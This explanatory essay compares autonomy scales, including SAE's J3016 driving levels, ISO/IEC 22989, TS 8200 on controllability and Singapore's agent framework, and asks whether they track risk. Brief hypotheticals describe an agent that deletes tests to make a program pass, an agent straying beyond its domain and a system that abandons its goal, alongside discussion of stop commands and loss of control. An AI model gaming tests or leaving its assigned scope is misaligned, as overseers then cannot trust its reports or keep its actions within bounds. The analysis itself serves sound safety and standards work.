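# Autonomy levels for AI agents in technical standards, and whether they track risk

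## What is an autonomy level, and what would it mean for one to track risk?

An autonomy level is a position on a numbered or named scale that sorts automated systems by how much they do without a person directing or approving their actions. Engineers made an early scale for remote-controlled undersea vehicles, and the car industry later adopted the idea for driving. Standards bodies and researchers now apply it to AI agents, AI systems that pursue a goal by choosing and carrying out actions, usually through software tools. Regulators, buyers and developers often take a higher level to mean a more dangerous system.

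Suppose a company runs two such agents. One works overnight, unsupervised, and can only open, search and summarise documents. The other needs an engineer's approval for every command, but holds credentials that would let it delete the company's customer database. The overnight agent ranks higher on almost any autonomy scale. But the worst it can do is produce a bad summary, while the supervised agent could delete years of records if the engineer carelessly approved a single command.

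The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's government regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's autonomy, meaning how far it can decide how to act towards a goal, from its "action-space", meaning the actions that its tools and permissions allow. (Permissions are the data, accounts, tools and machines that a system is technically able to read or change.) An autonomy level describes only the first of these. IMDA's example is four versions of a software-engineering agent. With little autonomy and a small action-space, the agent lists file directories and needs approval to open a particular file. With more autonomy but a small action-space, it searches and reads any file to diagnose a fault, but can't change anything. With little autonomy but a large action-space, it can browse the web and modify files, but only with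 approval at each step or under a fixed procedure. With more of both, it browses, writes code, runs tests and deploys the result by itself.

### Autonomy, automation and risk

There is no settled definition of an AI agent, as IMDA concedes. Automation is an older and wider term that covers machines as simple as a washing machine. The textbook chapter *Automation* gives a standard definition: a device or system that does all or part of a job that a human operator once did or conceivably could do.

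Autonomy is the extent to which a system acts without a person directing or approving its steps. IMDA traces it to two main sources, how much latitude the agent's instructions give it and how involved a human is, which can vary independently. An agent that follows a fixed procedure all night has little latitude and no supervisor, while one that draws up its own plan but stops for approval at each step has a lot of latitude and close supervision. Giving each agent a single number for autonomy requires deciding which factor counts for more.

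Severity is how much harm a failure does. Risk combines severity with the probability of the harm. Estimating that probability from records also requires knowing the exposure, which is how much people use the system, in miles, hours or tasks. For example, a hypothetical agent A might fail 100 times in a million tasks, while agent B fails 10 times in 20,000. A has ten times as many failures, but B fails five times as often per task, once in 2,000 against once in 10,000. If each failure costs $20,000 for A and $200 for B, the expected loss per task is $2 for A and 10 cents for B. A is therefore twenty times as risky as B, despite its lower failure rate.

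IMDA divides its risk factors the same way, into those that affect impact and those that affect likelihood. The impact factors include the tolerance for error in the field of use, access to sensitive data, whether the agent can write or only read, and whether and how easily its actions can be undone. IMDA counts autonomy as a likelihood factor, reasoning that freer agents are less predictable and so more likely to err. Access to external systems is in both lists because it lets an agent do damage outside its own system and gives attackers a way in.

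If that sorting is right, a more autonomous agent should fail more often, but each failure should do about as much harm as before. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026), however, draws on earlier research arguing that both the likelihood and the severity of harm grow with a system's degree of agency. Severity could plausibly grow because an error can continue for longer when nobody is watching. IMDA itself gives the example of a supply-chain agent that invents an inventory figure, causing later steps to order far too much or too little stock. A supervisor who catches such errors early makes failures less severe as well as less frequent. The disagreement is factual, so records of failures could in principle settle it.

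### Where the scales come from

Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people and computers could share the remote control of undersea vehicles, especially their manipulator arms and sensors. An operator at the time could record a routine for unscrewing a nut, start it with a button, and take back control of the arm by pulling on the control stick. This arrangement was neither manual control nor full automation. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels to counter the popular view that a system was either automated or not. Critics complained that the levels gave designers no guidance on how to use them, but according to the same textbook, the 1978 report was never intended to provide any.

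People now usually quote the ten levels in the form that Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, gave them. In paraphrase:

| Level | How computer and person divide the work |
|---|---|
| 1 | The computer gives no help; the person decides and acts |
| 2 | The computer sets out all the options |
| 3 | The computer narrows the options to a few |
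| 4 | The computer recommends one option |
| 5 | The computer carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | The computer acts after a limited time unless the person vetoes |
| 7 | The computer acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | The computer acts, and informs the person only on request |
| 9 | The computer acts, and informs the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | The computer decides everything, acts, and ignores the person |

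Levels 2 to 4 differ in how the computer advises the person. At level 5 the computer acts only if the person approves, and at level 6 it acts unless the person objects. Levels 7 to 9 differ only in how the computer reports what it has done. Reporting affects risk, since people can repair damage sooner if they hear about it. But the levels don't depend on what the computer acts on, so level 5 covers both a robot arm that picks up a bolt and an agent that deletes a database, provided a person approved the action.

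Parasuraman and colleagues also saw that a single scale leaves out many differences between systems. They separated four functions (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out) and let a designer automate each to a different degree, so a system has a profile instead of a level. A program that monitors every card payment and scores it for fraud, but leaves a clerk to decide on a block and make it, has the profile high, high, low, low. Unlike the fraud program, a payroll program moves money, but if a clerk works out and enters the amounts, its profile is low, low, low, high. Neither program is more automated in every function, so ranking them overall requires someone to choose how much weight each function gets.

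Their model was a tool for choosing how far to automate. The main criteria were effects on the human operator: workload, situational awareness, complacency and loss of skill. The reliability of the automation and the consequences of a bad decision were secondary criteria. Designers therefore had to assess the consequences of failure separately when choosing a level, and nobody could infer those consequences from the level afterwards.

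Researchers did not settle on ten levels either. MITRE's *Automation in Aviation*, a review of this older research, covers both the ten-level scale and a five-level scale used by Endsley and Kiris (1995), which runs from manual control to full automation.

### What the numbers can carry

A nominal classification sorts things into kinds without ranking them. Liu and colleagues divide agents into seven unranked types, among them coding assistants, knowledge assistants and physical agents such as robots. If they had numbered the types, the numbers would only have been labels. An ordinal scale does rank, so level 4 is higher than level 3 on some property, but the steps between levels need not be equal. On the ten-level scale, for example, the step from 4 to 5 gives the computer the job of acting, while the step from 8 to 9 changes who decides whether a report goes out.

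This limits the arithmetic, because an average is meaningful only if the gaps between grades are comparable. Liu and colleagues' scheme, ARC, grades an agent 1, 2 or 3 on each of twelve dimensions, such as reversibility and data sensitivity, and then averages the grades. With just two dimensions, an agent that scores 2 and 2 would tie with one that scores 1 and 3, since both average 2. If the top grade were labelled 10 instead of 3, the order of the grades would stay the same but the averages would become 2 and 5.5, so the tie depends on the choice of labels.

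ARC largely avoids the problem through a second rule, which uses only the ranking and puts an agent in the high-risk category if it gets the top grade on any one dimension. In fact, the average never changes an agent's category. The low-risk category requires a 1 on every dimension, and an average of 1.5 or more, the threshold for medium risk, requires at least one score of 2 or 3, which already rules out the low-risk category.

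The more important question about an ordinal scale is which property it orders. A scale might rank systems correctly by autonomy without ranking them by harm at all. For a regulator who cares about harm, the levels would then be nominal labels.

### What kind of document sets the level

The documents that contain these scales have different purposes. A terminology standard defines words so that an engineer and a buyer who both say "level 3" mean the same thing. The best-known example is the set of driving automation levels from SAE International, an engineering society.

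A technical specification is more provisional than an International Standard. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes one when work is still under technical development, or when its members cannot yet agree on a full standard. The specification is available for immediate use, and ISO collects feedback on it and may later convert it into an International Standard. ISO also publishes Technical Reports, which contain information such as survey data or the state of the art and are not meant to impose requirements.

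IMDA's framework is voluntary guidance. It contains recommended practices and case studies from companies, and IMDA revises it as practice changes. Liu and colleagues describe the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and ISO's management standard for AI as largely voluntary too, and contrast them with the European Union's AI Act, which places binding obligations on high-risk systems.

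Compliance with standards is voluntary, according to the US International Trade Administration, while compliance with technical regulations is mandatory under the World Trade Organization's *Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade*. A technical regulation may deal with terminology alone, so a government can make a definition from a voluntary standard legally binding.

Whether it is fair to criticize an autonomy scale for failing to predict harm depends on how the scale is used. A terminology standard has done its job if it defines its levels clearly, even if they predict nothing about accidents. But once a law or purchasing contract attaches heavier duties to a higher level, someone is relying on the level to predict harm, and it is fair to criticize the scale if it doesn't.

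### Three tests

A level could track risk in a weak sense or a strong one, and a scale that passes one test may fail another.

The *agreement test* is whether different assessors assign the same level to the same system. If one assessor puts an agent at level 2 and another puts it at level 4, any link between level and failures will depend on which assessor's level was recorded. Liu and colleagues list this among the limits of their own scheme, since users may interpret the grades differently and get different results. Agreement is necessary for levels to track risk, but it is not sufficient, because assessors could agree on levels that are unrelated to harm.

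The *trend test* is whether failures become more probable, or more severe, as the level rises. Probability and severity need separate answers, because IMDA's sorting of risk factors implies that probability rises with the level but gives no reason to expect that severity does. Probability here means a rate per mile, hour or task, since a popular system will have more failures simply because it is used more. Research on industrial control gives some reason for caution about the test's outcome. Jamieson and Skraaning report that human-factors models have been of little use for predicting performance in studies of people working with automation on complex process-control tasks, and performance is much closer than harm to what those models describe.

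The *like-for-like test* checks whether the level still predicts anything once permissions, setting and exposure are known. It compares systems that have the same access, work in the same kind of setting and do the same amount of work, but differ in level. Raw records can make autonomy look more or less risky than it is. For example, developers who trust an agent to run alone may also give it wider permissions, and autonomy then appears to have caused damage that the permissions made possible.

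A careless reader could also make the opposite error and conclude that autonomy makes agents safe. Dayos, an enterprise-automation company whose practice IMDA describes, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could reverse it, and whether a person could realistically review each step. Its agent now handles the lowest-risk 60% of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30%, it proposes a fix that an engineer must approve. It does not handle the remaining 10%, which includes security changes. The agent's most autonomous work should therefore produce the mildest failures in Dayos's records, because the company gave it the most autonomy on the requests with the least risk.

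ARC's worked examples illustrate the test on a small scale. Liu and colleagues assign each agent an autonomy level from 1 to 5, and level 5 alone is enough to put an agent in the high-risk category. Yet their decision-support system, at level 1 or 2, is rated high risk because it handles regulated data, while their purchasing agent, at level 3, is rated medium. Removing both the autonomy level and the separate autonomy score from the calculation leaves all seven example agents in the same categories. The scores are hypothetical, so the examples are not evidence about real failures, but they show that a scheme can treat the top autonomy level as a sign of high risk even when other properties determine the category in every example.

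A level that fails the like-for-like test may still be useful. If unattended agents usually hold broad permissions, a buyer who cannot inspect an agent's permissions can infer something about them from its level. And where running unattended requires standing access to accounts, the wider permissions are a consequence of autonomy, so a comparison that holds them fixed will understate autonomy's effect. The level is no longer a good guide to permissions when an agent breaks the usual pattern, such as the closely supervised one that can delete the database.

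## How do the driving automation levels work?

The driving automation levels run from 0 to 5, and several scales for AI agents are modeled on them. SAE International first issued the levels in 2014. The current edition, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), is usually called J3016. SAE revised it jointly with ISO, which publishes a technically equivalent text as PAS 22736.

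Most of the levels come from a 2013 report by Germany's Federal Highway Research Institute on the legal consequences of vehicle automation. SAE International adopted them with some adjustments, such as adding full automation as a sixth level. This legal background helps explain why the levels specify who is supposed to be driving, which a court needs to know after a crash.

SAE's J3016 grades "driving automation". It avoids the word "autonomous" because roboticists used it for systems that can make decisions independently and self-sufficiently, and a car that depends on communication with outside entities doesn't meet that definition. The levels still describe a kind of autonomy, because they depend on how much of the driving is left to a person.

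### The driving task and its parts

The *dynamic driving task* is everything someone must do in real time to operate a vehicle in traffic. It includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens there, planning manoeuvres and signalling. It excludes decisions about where and when to go, so a car doesn't reach a higher level by planning its own route.

One part of the driving task is *object and event detection and response*: noticing and recognising things, such as a pedestrian or a braking lorry, and reacting appropriately. A car can be good at staying in its lane and keeping its distance from the vehicle ahead but still lack much of this ability.

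The *operational design domain* is the set of conditions, such as road type, speed and weather, in which a manufacturer designs a feature to work. One of SAE's examples is a vehicle that works only on a particular military base, in daylight, at up to 25 miles per hour.

*Fallback* is the response when a system fails or leaves its operational design domain. A person performing the fallback can keep driving manually, if the car is still drivable, or bring it to a *minimal risk condition*. This is a stable, stopped state that makes a crash less likely. An automated system performing the fallback has to reach a minimal risk condition by itself. Parking on the hard shoulder qualifies, but stopping in the lane of travel can too, even though another vehicle might still hit the car there.

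Automation counts towards a level only if it is sustained. Automatic emergency braking doesn't count because it acts only for a moment. Conventional cruise control doesn't count either, because it holds a speed without responding to other traffic. A car with excellent emergency braking and nothing else switched on is therefore at Level 0, the same as a car with no safety electronics, even though the first car is presumably safer.

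### Levels 0 to 5

SAE International assigns levels by five criteria, which amount to a series of questions about a feature:

1. Does it continuously handle either the steering or the speed? If not, it is Level 0.
2. Does it handle both at once? If not, it is Level 1.
3. Does it also do all of the detecting and responding? If not, it is Level 2.
4. Does it also perform the fallback whenever one is necessary? If not, it is Level 3.
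5. Does it work only within an operational design domain? If so, it is Level 4. If not, it is Level 5.

Each answer changes the job of the person in the driver's seat:

| Level and name | The person's job while the feature is on |
|---|---|
| 0, No Driving Automation | Does all the driving |
| 1, Driver Assistance | Does either the steering or the speed, watches the road and supervises the feature |
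| 2, Partial Driving Automation | Watches the road, supervises the feature and steps in whenever necessary, with or without a warning |
| 3, Conditional Driving Automation | Need not supervise, but must take over if the system asks or the car evidently breaks down |
| 4, High Driving Automation | Is a passenger, as long as the car stays within its operational design domain |
| 5, Full Driving Automation | Is a passenger wherever a typical driver could drive |

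The largest change in the person's job comes between Levels 2 and 3. A Level 2 feature can't recognise or respond to some events, so the driver has to keep watching for them. At Level 3 the person becomes what SAE calls a "fallback-ready user", who can look away but has to respond to a request to intervene. The system must keep driving for at least several seconds after making the request. SAE compares this to a fire alarm, which people can react to without having monitored it. The user should also notice an obvious mechanical failure, such as a burst tyre, even if the system makes no request.

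Barbara Wendling, who chaired the SAE committee responsible for J3016, explained in an interview that a system can't hand control to a person in the middle of an emergency (SAE International, *SAE revises levels of driving automation*, 2021). A Level 3 system therefore has to deal with anything urgent before handing over. Wendling added that German law already required this.

A Level 3 system may be able to pull over by itself in some circumstances. It qualifies as Level 4 only if it can reach a minimal risk condition whenever one is necessary within its operational design domain. Wendling gives the example of a system that doesn't qualify because it can park on a hard shoulder but can't reach a minimal risk condition if a failure occurs on a bridge without one. With a Level 4 motorway feature, the person can sleep. The car may alert them as the motorway ends, but if they don't wake up, it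 stops by itself.

Level 5 removes the restrictions on weather, place and time of day. But the car may still stop and wait in a white-out snowstorm or at a flooded road, since a human driver couldn't manage those conditions either.

### One car at several levels

The levels apply to whichever feature is on, so one car can change levels several times during a trip. SAE International gives the example of a car with adaptive cruise control (Level 1), a highway assistant (Level 2), a traffic-jam feature for freeways (Level 3) and automated valet parking (Level 4).

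Suppose someone drives to work in a car with several automation features. On local streets, with every feature off, the car is at Level 0. On a faster road, the owner switches on adaptive cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead while the owner steers. On the freeway, a highway assistant also steers, but the owner must keep watching the road. When traffic slows to a crawl, the owner switches to a traffic-jam feature and can read email. Once the jam clears, the car is outside that feature's operational design domain (the conditions it is designed for), and the system prompts the owner to take over. At the office, the owner gets out and the car finds a parking space by itself.

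Calling this a "Level 4 car" would be misleading, since a person drives it for most of the trip. It would also confuse anyone studying its crashes, because a freeway crash with the highway assistant on is a Level 2 crash. SAE makes an exception only for vehicles that a person never drives in normal use, where the feature and the vehicle effectively have the same level.

The car's parking feature has the highest automation level but operates at low speed. If the car parks at 5 miles per hour and uses the highway assistant at 70, it has 196 times as much kinetic energy on the highway, because kinetic energy rises with the square of speed. A failure of the Level 2 highway assistant could therefore do far more damage than a failure of the Level 4 parking feature.

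### Reading the levels as a risk scale

SAE International warns against several of the inferences that someone would need to make to use the levels in this way.

J3016 imposes no requirements on manufacturers, and its levels don't measure how well a system performs. SAE gives the example of a feature that occasionally relies on a remote person to perform the fallback. This makes the feature Level 3 rather than Level 4, but SAE considers it wrong to conclude that the feature is "unsafe". Meeting the definition of Level 4 doesn't show that a feature is safe either. Two Level 4 features can both do the whole driving task and stop the vehicle when something breaks, while one misjudges gaps in traffic a hundred times as often as the other.

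SAE also states that manufacturers assign the levels and nobody measures them. No complete set of tests could establish a feature's level, because the level expresses what the manufacturer intends the feature and the user to do. The level therefore stays the same when either of them does something else. A Level 5 feature that meets a road it can't handle doesn't automatically drop to Level 4. A person who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is on is still the fallback-ready user, even though being asleep makes them incapable of the fallback and greatly increases the risk.

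SAE assigns levels by design intent, so a prototype Level 4 feature is still classified as Level 4 when a safety driver watches the road and corrects its mistakes, although the division of work resembles Level 2. Records of Level 4 driving can therefore mix supervised tests with driverless service. A low crash rate in such records might be due to the safety drivers, so an analyst would have to separate the supervised tests from the driverless service before concluding anything about the level.

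Different assessors will easily agree on a feature's level if they all copy the manufacturer's label, but an outsider who doubts the label has no test to settle the matter. However, as Wendling told SAE International, a manufacturer can't claim that a feature does the whole driving task and also tell drivers to keep watching in case of mistakes. A company that advertises a Level 2 feature as Level 3 risks serious liability, and its competitors are likely to expose it.

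Under the heading "nominal, rather than ordinal", SAE International includes the clause that most directly contradicts reading the levels as a measure of risk. It says that the numbers imply no ranking by merit, technical sophistication or order of deployment, and that fractions such as 2.5 are incorrect. But from Level 0 to Level 4, each step gives the system another part of the job and takes none away, and SAE describes a "step-wise progression", so "nominal" is too strong if it means that the levels have no order at all. They are ordered by how much of the job the system does, not by merit, and nothing in their definitions orders them by harm.

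The step from Level 4 to Level 5 only removes the limits on where and when the system can work, whereas each earlier step gives the system a new part of the job. SAE acknowledges that a system's role and its operating conditions are independent, and that J3016 combines them into a single set of levels for simplicity. A full description of a feature at Levels 1 to 4 therefore needs both the level and the operational design domain.

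A vehicle's automation level doesn't specify its operational design domain, which also affects its risk. Some airport shuttles have operated at Level 4 for decades, on fixed courses with barriers that keep everything else out. SAE points out that a Level 3 feature that drives on open roads, in mixed traffic and bad weather, needs much more capable technology. Such a feature also encounters many more things it could hit. A comparison of their crashes would reflect barriers and weather as well as automation, so a fair comparison would have to hold the operational design domain fixed. An operator of Level 4 taxis could also reduce its risk by suspending service in snow, without changing the taxis' level.

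A car's level can also depend on how a remote operator helps it. In an example from Wendling's interview, a driverless car can pass a double-parked vehicle only by crossing into the oncoming lane. If someone in a control centre steers the car past with a joystick, the car is Level 3. If that person only sends instructions and the car carries them out, the car is Level 4. The oncoming traffic is the same in both cases. One arrangement may well be safer, for instance because a video link can lag, but the levels don't indicate which.

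Two systems at the same level can also differ in ways that plausibly matter for safety. For example, the level doesn't depend on how a system checks that the driver is paying attention. In 2021 both General Motors' Super Cruise and Tesla's Autopilot were Level 2, so their drivers had to pay attention at all times. Super Cruise used a camera to check the driver's face and switched itself off if the driver was inattentive. Tesla had relied on sensors in the steering wheel, which some drivers defeated by hanging a weight on it. It was only starting to use a cabin camera to check attention that year.

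J3016 contains one remark about how a hazard varies by level. SAE International considers monitoring of users mainly useful at Levels 2 and 3. It reports that evidence from the field has not revealed significant misuse at Level 1, and that at Levels 4 and 5 the system can reach a minimal risk condition without help. If so, the danger from inattentive users should be greatest at Levels 2 and 3 rather than rising steadily with the level. SAE gives no figures, so this is only a reason to look for such a pattern in crash data.

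### China's version

China has its own national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Taxonomy of Driving Automation for Vehicles* (2021), numbered GB/T 40429-2021. It took effect on 1 March 2022. Until then carmakers in China had described their systems in a variety of ways, many of them misleading, according to CnEVPost's *China's definition of driving automation levels comes into effect* (2022). The Chinese levels match SAE's closely, with the main differences at the two ends:

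| Level | SAE | China |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Any driving without sustained automation, including in a car with no electronic aids | Only systems that detect and respond to some objects and events, such as emergency braking |
| 1 | The system does the steering or the speed | The same, as "partial driver assistance" |
| 2 | The system does both | The same, as "combined driver assistance" |
| 3 | The system does the whole driving task, and a person is the fallback | The same, as "conditionally automated driving" |
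| 4 | The system also performs the fallback, within an operational design domain | The same, but within a broader "operational design condition" |
| 5 | The system does all this wherever a typical driver could drive | The same, though conditions on the vehicle or its occupants may remain |

In J3016, Level 0 covers every system that doesn't qualify for a higher level. China's scale requires even a Level 0 system to have some ability to detect objects, so it excludes plain cruise control, which has none.

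The Chinese standard's "operational design condition" covers the road, traffic and weather, as SAE's operational design domain does, but also the state of the vehicle, the driver and the passengers. A Chinese Level 4 system must check whether the people in the car meet any conditions set for them. If they don't, and nobody responds to its request to intervene, it must carry out a manoeuvre to minimise the risk. The Chinese standard therefore takes into account the actual state of the people in the car, whereas SAE's levels are based on the roles the manufacturer expects them to play.

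The Standardization Administration of China also lists what a system at each level "shall" do, while SAE says its levels impose no requirements. For example, a Level 4 system must detect its own failures and keep control until the car has reached a minimal risk condition or a driver has taken over. These requirements determine whether a system belongs to a level, but they don't set a maximum crash rate. The Chinese standard is also recommended rather than mandatory, as the "T" in its number indicates.

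Binding safety rules are in a separate document. China Daily's *Safety standard unveiled for autonomous driving systems* (2026) reported that China's industry ministry announced a mandatory safety standard for automated driving systems in August 2026. *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide to the country's rules, identifies it as GB 44721-2026, which applies to Levels 3 and 4 from 1 July 2027. Another standard covers Level 2. A system's level therefore helps determine which rules a Chinese manufacturer has to follow. The rules can differ by level even if the regulator doesn't believe that higher levels are more dangerous, because a Level 3 system needs rules about handing over to a person and a Level 4 system needs rules about stopping without one.

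### The pending revision

ISO and SAE are working on a successor to the 2021 text. iTeh Standards' catalogue entry for PAS 22736, *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems*, lists it as "to be revised", with that stage starting in June 2023. A project page of the same title from DIN, the German standards institute, gives a start date of August 2023 and lists a committee draft for a technical specification. ISO still lists the 2021 edition as the published one, so its definitions and its single scale for role and operating conditions remain current.

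### The case for the levels

The best defence of the levels is that they allocate responsibility clearly, as they were designed to do. SAE International's list of purposes for J3016, which does not include predicting crashes, begins with clarifying the role of the human driver, if there is one, while the automation is on. The second purpose is to settle questions of scope for laws and standards.

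Wendling defended the levels along these lines to SAE International, calling them a convention that could have been different but is comprehensive and coherent. The committee wanted a very bright line between Level 2, where the person has to watch the road, and Level 3, where they don't, so Wendling rejected "Level 2-Plus", a label some suppliers use for advanced driver assistance. A driver who believes a system is somewhere in between might watch half the time, which no manufacturer intends.

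Ignoring performance makes the levels a poor risk scale, but a scale that graded performance would be worse for this purpose. Suppose engineers improved a Level 2 feature until it made a serious mistake only once a year. A performance scale would presumably move it to a higher level, and its drivers might then stop watching. If the feature still couldn't recognise its own mistakes and warn of them, those drivers would have no protection when it made one. Under J3016, the feature stays at Level 2, so the instruction to the driver stays the same.

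The levels assign responsibility for parts of the driving, not directly for damages. SAE describes them as technical rather than legal. Courts must still apply their own law, though the levels can help them establish what a company promised. According to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards*, China's Supreme People's Court instructed judges in September 2026 to decide compensation for automated-driving crashes under the existing civil code and traffic law. The guidance also provides remedies against companies that misrepresent a system's automation level.

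The defence has also become more complicated as more people have taken part in the driving. *SAE J3016 as a Learning Device for the Driving Automation Community* (Eley, King and colleagues, 2024) describes how J3016 began as common terminology for engineers and later grew to cover human roles, fleet operations and remote assistance centres. The line between Levels 3 and 4 can now depend on what someone in a distant control centre does, which is harder for a passenger or a police officer to see than whether someone is holding the steering wheel.

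SAE also bears some of the blame when people misread the levels. Wendling called J3016 an engineering standard that is not really aimed at the general public, yet its guiding principles include being useful to the media and in public discourse. The committee knew that ascending numbers look like a ranking, since it added a clause saying they are not one. J3016's headings offer "category" as an alternative to "level", but almost everyone says "level".

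Other documents set performance requirements. In April 2026, Japan's industry ministry announced two international standards, ISO 23792-1 and 23792-2, that set requirements for the basic functions of an automated driving system and for extra ones such as changing lanes (METI, 2026). The series covers "motorway chauffeur" systems, which do the whole driving task and prompt a person to take over before they disengage, as at Level 3. The responsible ISO committee's page, *Driving automation and safety systems* (ISO/TC 204), lists PAS 22736 among the series' references. Unlike the taxonomy, these standards include test procedures, so they can separate a competent Level 3 system from an incompetent one. But they assume that the person is available and responds to requests to take over, so a system could pass every test and still crash because the person in the driver's seat was asleep.

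## How do ISO and IEC documents grade autonomy in AI systems?

The driving levels all refer to one well-defined task. A scale for AI systems in general has to cover everything from spam filters to agents that write software, so it can't be based on who is steering. ISO and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) jointly published a general scale in *Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC 22989, 2022), a standard that gives companies, regulators and the writers of other standards a common vocabulary.

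Clause 5.13, "Autonomy, heteronomy and automation", contains a table of seven named levels. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024), a report on general-purpose AI, reproduces the lower six, and the seventh is autonomy as ISO/IEC 22989 defines it. The examples here are hypothetical:

| Level | Meaning | Example in software development |
|---|---|---|
| No automation | The operator fully controls the system | A programmer types in a plain text editor |
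| Assistance | The system helps an operator | The system suggests the next line of code |
| Partial automation | Some sub-functions are fully automatic, but an external agent controls the system | An agent edits files and runs tests, but a programmer approves each command |
| Conditional automation | The system keeps up a specific job while an external agent stands ready to take over | An agent works through a list of bugs while a programmer watches |
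| High automation | The system does parts of its mission without outside intervention | An agent writes and tests a fix alone, and a programmer deploys it |
| Full automation | The system can do its entire mission without outside intervention | An agent writes, tests and deploys the fix |
| Autonomy | The system can change its goal or intended domain of use without outside intervention, control or oversight | An agent drops the software project and takes up another goal |

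The names of the lower six levels closely resemble SAE's, but the criteria are looser. SAE separates Level 4 from Level 5 by whether a feature works only within an operational design domain. Full automation in ISO/IEC 22989 requires only that the system can complete its mission. A driverless taxi whose mission is to carry passengers around one city in good weather has "high" automation under SAE's levels and arguably "full" automation under ISO/IEC's.

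### Automation without autonomy

ISO/IEC calls a system automated if it functions without human intervention under specified conditions. The table reserves "autonomous" for systems that can also modify their own goal or intended domain of use. ISO/IEC would therefore class what most people mean by an agent's autonomy as automation.

A system below the top level is *heteronomous*, meaning it operates under the constraint of external intervention, control or oversight. ISO/IEC's later *Controllability of automated artificial intelligence systems* (2024) describes heteronomous systems as ranging from no external control to direct control. This is hard to reconcile with the definition, since a system under no external control is hardly constrained by it. The most likely explanation is that an unattended system still counts as heteronomous because someone else chose its goal and domain.

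The difference in vocabulary could matter in a contract. Suppose a hospital bans "autonomous" AI and cites ISO/IEC 22989 for the definition. A supplier could still deliver an agent that reschedules patients' appointments unsupervised for a month, provided the agent can't change its goal or domain.

*Autonomous systems*, a glossary entry from the Bavarian research institute bidt, points out that ISO/IEC's definition contradicts several others, in which the goals are predetermined. The entry also questions how a system's "own" goal would relate to people's reasons for building it. Companies rarely want a product that might abandon the job its customers bought it for, so few products are likely to be designed to reach the top level, though some might reach it by malfunctioning.

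An agent that splits "repair the login page" into smaller tasks is choosing steps towards its goal without changing the goal. An agent that is told to make a program pass its tests and deletes the tests is harder to classify. The user would probably say it abandoned the goal, but an engineer might say it followed the instruction too literally. The definition refers to what a system is capable of and doesn't distinguish designed abilities from faults, so this agent might count as autonomous even though nobody intended it to be.

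The boundary of a domain can be just as unclear. An agent built to answer billing questions may give medical advice because a customer asks for it, arguably widening its domain of use without changing its goal of being helpful.

ISO/IEC's controllability document warns of possible unwanted consequences if a system may decide or act without any external intervention, control or oversight. This is a reason to be wary of the top level, but a system can reach it without being dangerous. For example, a chess program that could decide to play draughts instead would be harmless, even though it would be autonomous by this definition.

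### Placing an agent in the table

ISO/IEC defines an AI agent as any automated entity that senses its surroundings, responds to them and acts to achieve its goals. This definition arguably includes a thermostat, so one can infer little about a system's level of autonomy from the term "agent" alone.

Most current software agents fall between partial and full automation, depending on how people run them. The overnight agent that only searches and summarises documents is at full automation if it finishes the job alone. The closely supervised agent that could delete a customer database is at partial automation, three levels lower.

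An agent's level also depends on how someone describes its mission. Suppose an agent writes and tests a fix for a website without help, and an engineer then deploys it. If the mission is to produce a tested fix, the agent has full automation. If the mission is to repair the live website, the agent does only part of it alone and has high automation. An assessor who counts the engineer's approval as control could choose partial automation. The agent behaves the same way and could do the same harm in all three cases.

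SAE avoids much of this difficulty by defining the driving task in detail. Each instruction can give a general-purpose agent a new mission, so no standard could list its missions in advance.

The levels also mix a system's capability with whether someone is supervising it. Full automation depends on what the system can do, whereas conditional automation requires an external agent to be ready to take over. An agent that could finish a job alone, but whose user watches it and is ready to step in, fits both descriptions. If the user stopped watching, the agent would be riskier even though its capability hadn't changed.

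The external agent need not be a person. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* distinguishes "human-in-the-loop" supervision, in which a person influences most or all decisions, from "human-on-the-loop" supervision, in which a person watches but usually doesn't need to intervene. But it also treats the degree of supervision as independent of who or what supervises, and gives a rule-based program as an example of a non-human supervisor.

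An agent that waits for a program's approval can therefore have the same level as one that waits for an engineer's, although the two arrangements could fail in different ways. A program can check the thousandth command as carefully as the first, but only for dangers its programmers anticipated. An engineer might recognise an unfamiliar danger, but by the thousandth command might be approving commands without reading them.

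In the introduction to the standard, ISO/IEC hopes that concepts and categories of AI will help people compare products on properties such as safety, security and reliability. The automation levels alone aren't enough to compare safety, because none of them refers to what a system could damage.

### Controllability

ISO/IEC TS 8200, a technical specification from April 2024, covers controllability, the ability to intervene in a system whatever its level of automation. ISO/IEC uses "controller" for an authorised person or other external agent that exercises control. A system is controllable if it can show its state to a controller and can accept and carry out the controller's instructions.

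A system can be both highly automated and highly controllable. An unattended agent that stops within a second of an order is easier to control than a supervised one that does not respond to orders until it has finished its current command. But someone still has to give the order, so even a highly controllable agent can run without anyone controlling it.

TS 8200 uses "controllability levels" (clause 7.3), which grade how controllable a system is rather than how automated it is. The specification also covers functional tests of controllability, whereas SAE says that no complete set of tests could establish a driving feature's level. An outsider who doubts a claim about controllability could at least test whether the stop command works.

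Such tests have limits. ISO/IEC acknowledges that developers can't fully determine a deep-learning model's possible outputs in advance, so the model may always have states that nobody has identified. A system can also enter what TS 8200 calls an "out of control state", in which it can't receive or execute instructions, for example because communication has failed. A stop button that works reliably in the laboratory might therefore fail when an agent loses its network connection.

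Several of the document's concepts relate more directly to harm than the automation levels do. One is the cost of transferring control, which includes time. If an agent runs 50 commands a minute and its supervisor needs 30 seconds to understand a problem and take over, the agent will run another 25 commands in that time. A slower agent under the same supervision might run only one. Both could be classed as conditional automation, but the faster one could do much more damage before anyone stopped it.

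TS 8200 also separates being safe from working as specified. In ISO/IEC's example, an AI system for credit applications wrongly predicts a repayment risk, which blocks a loan. The system has failed to work as specified, but it hasn't entered an unsafe state. An agent can also work as specified and still cause harm, for example by deleting a database of company records after an engineer carelessly approves the command.

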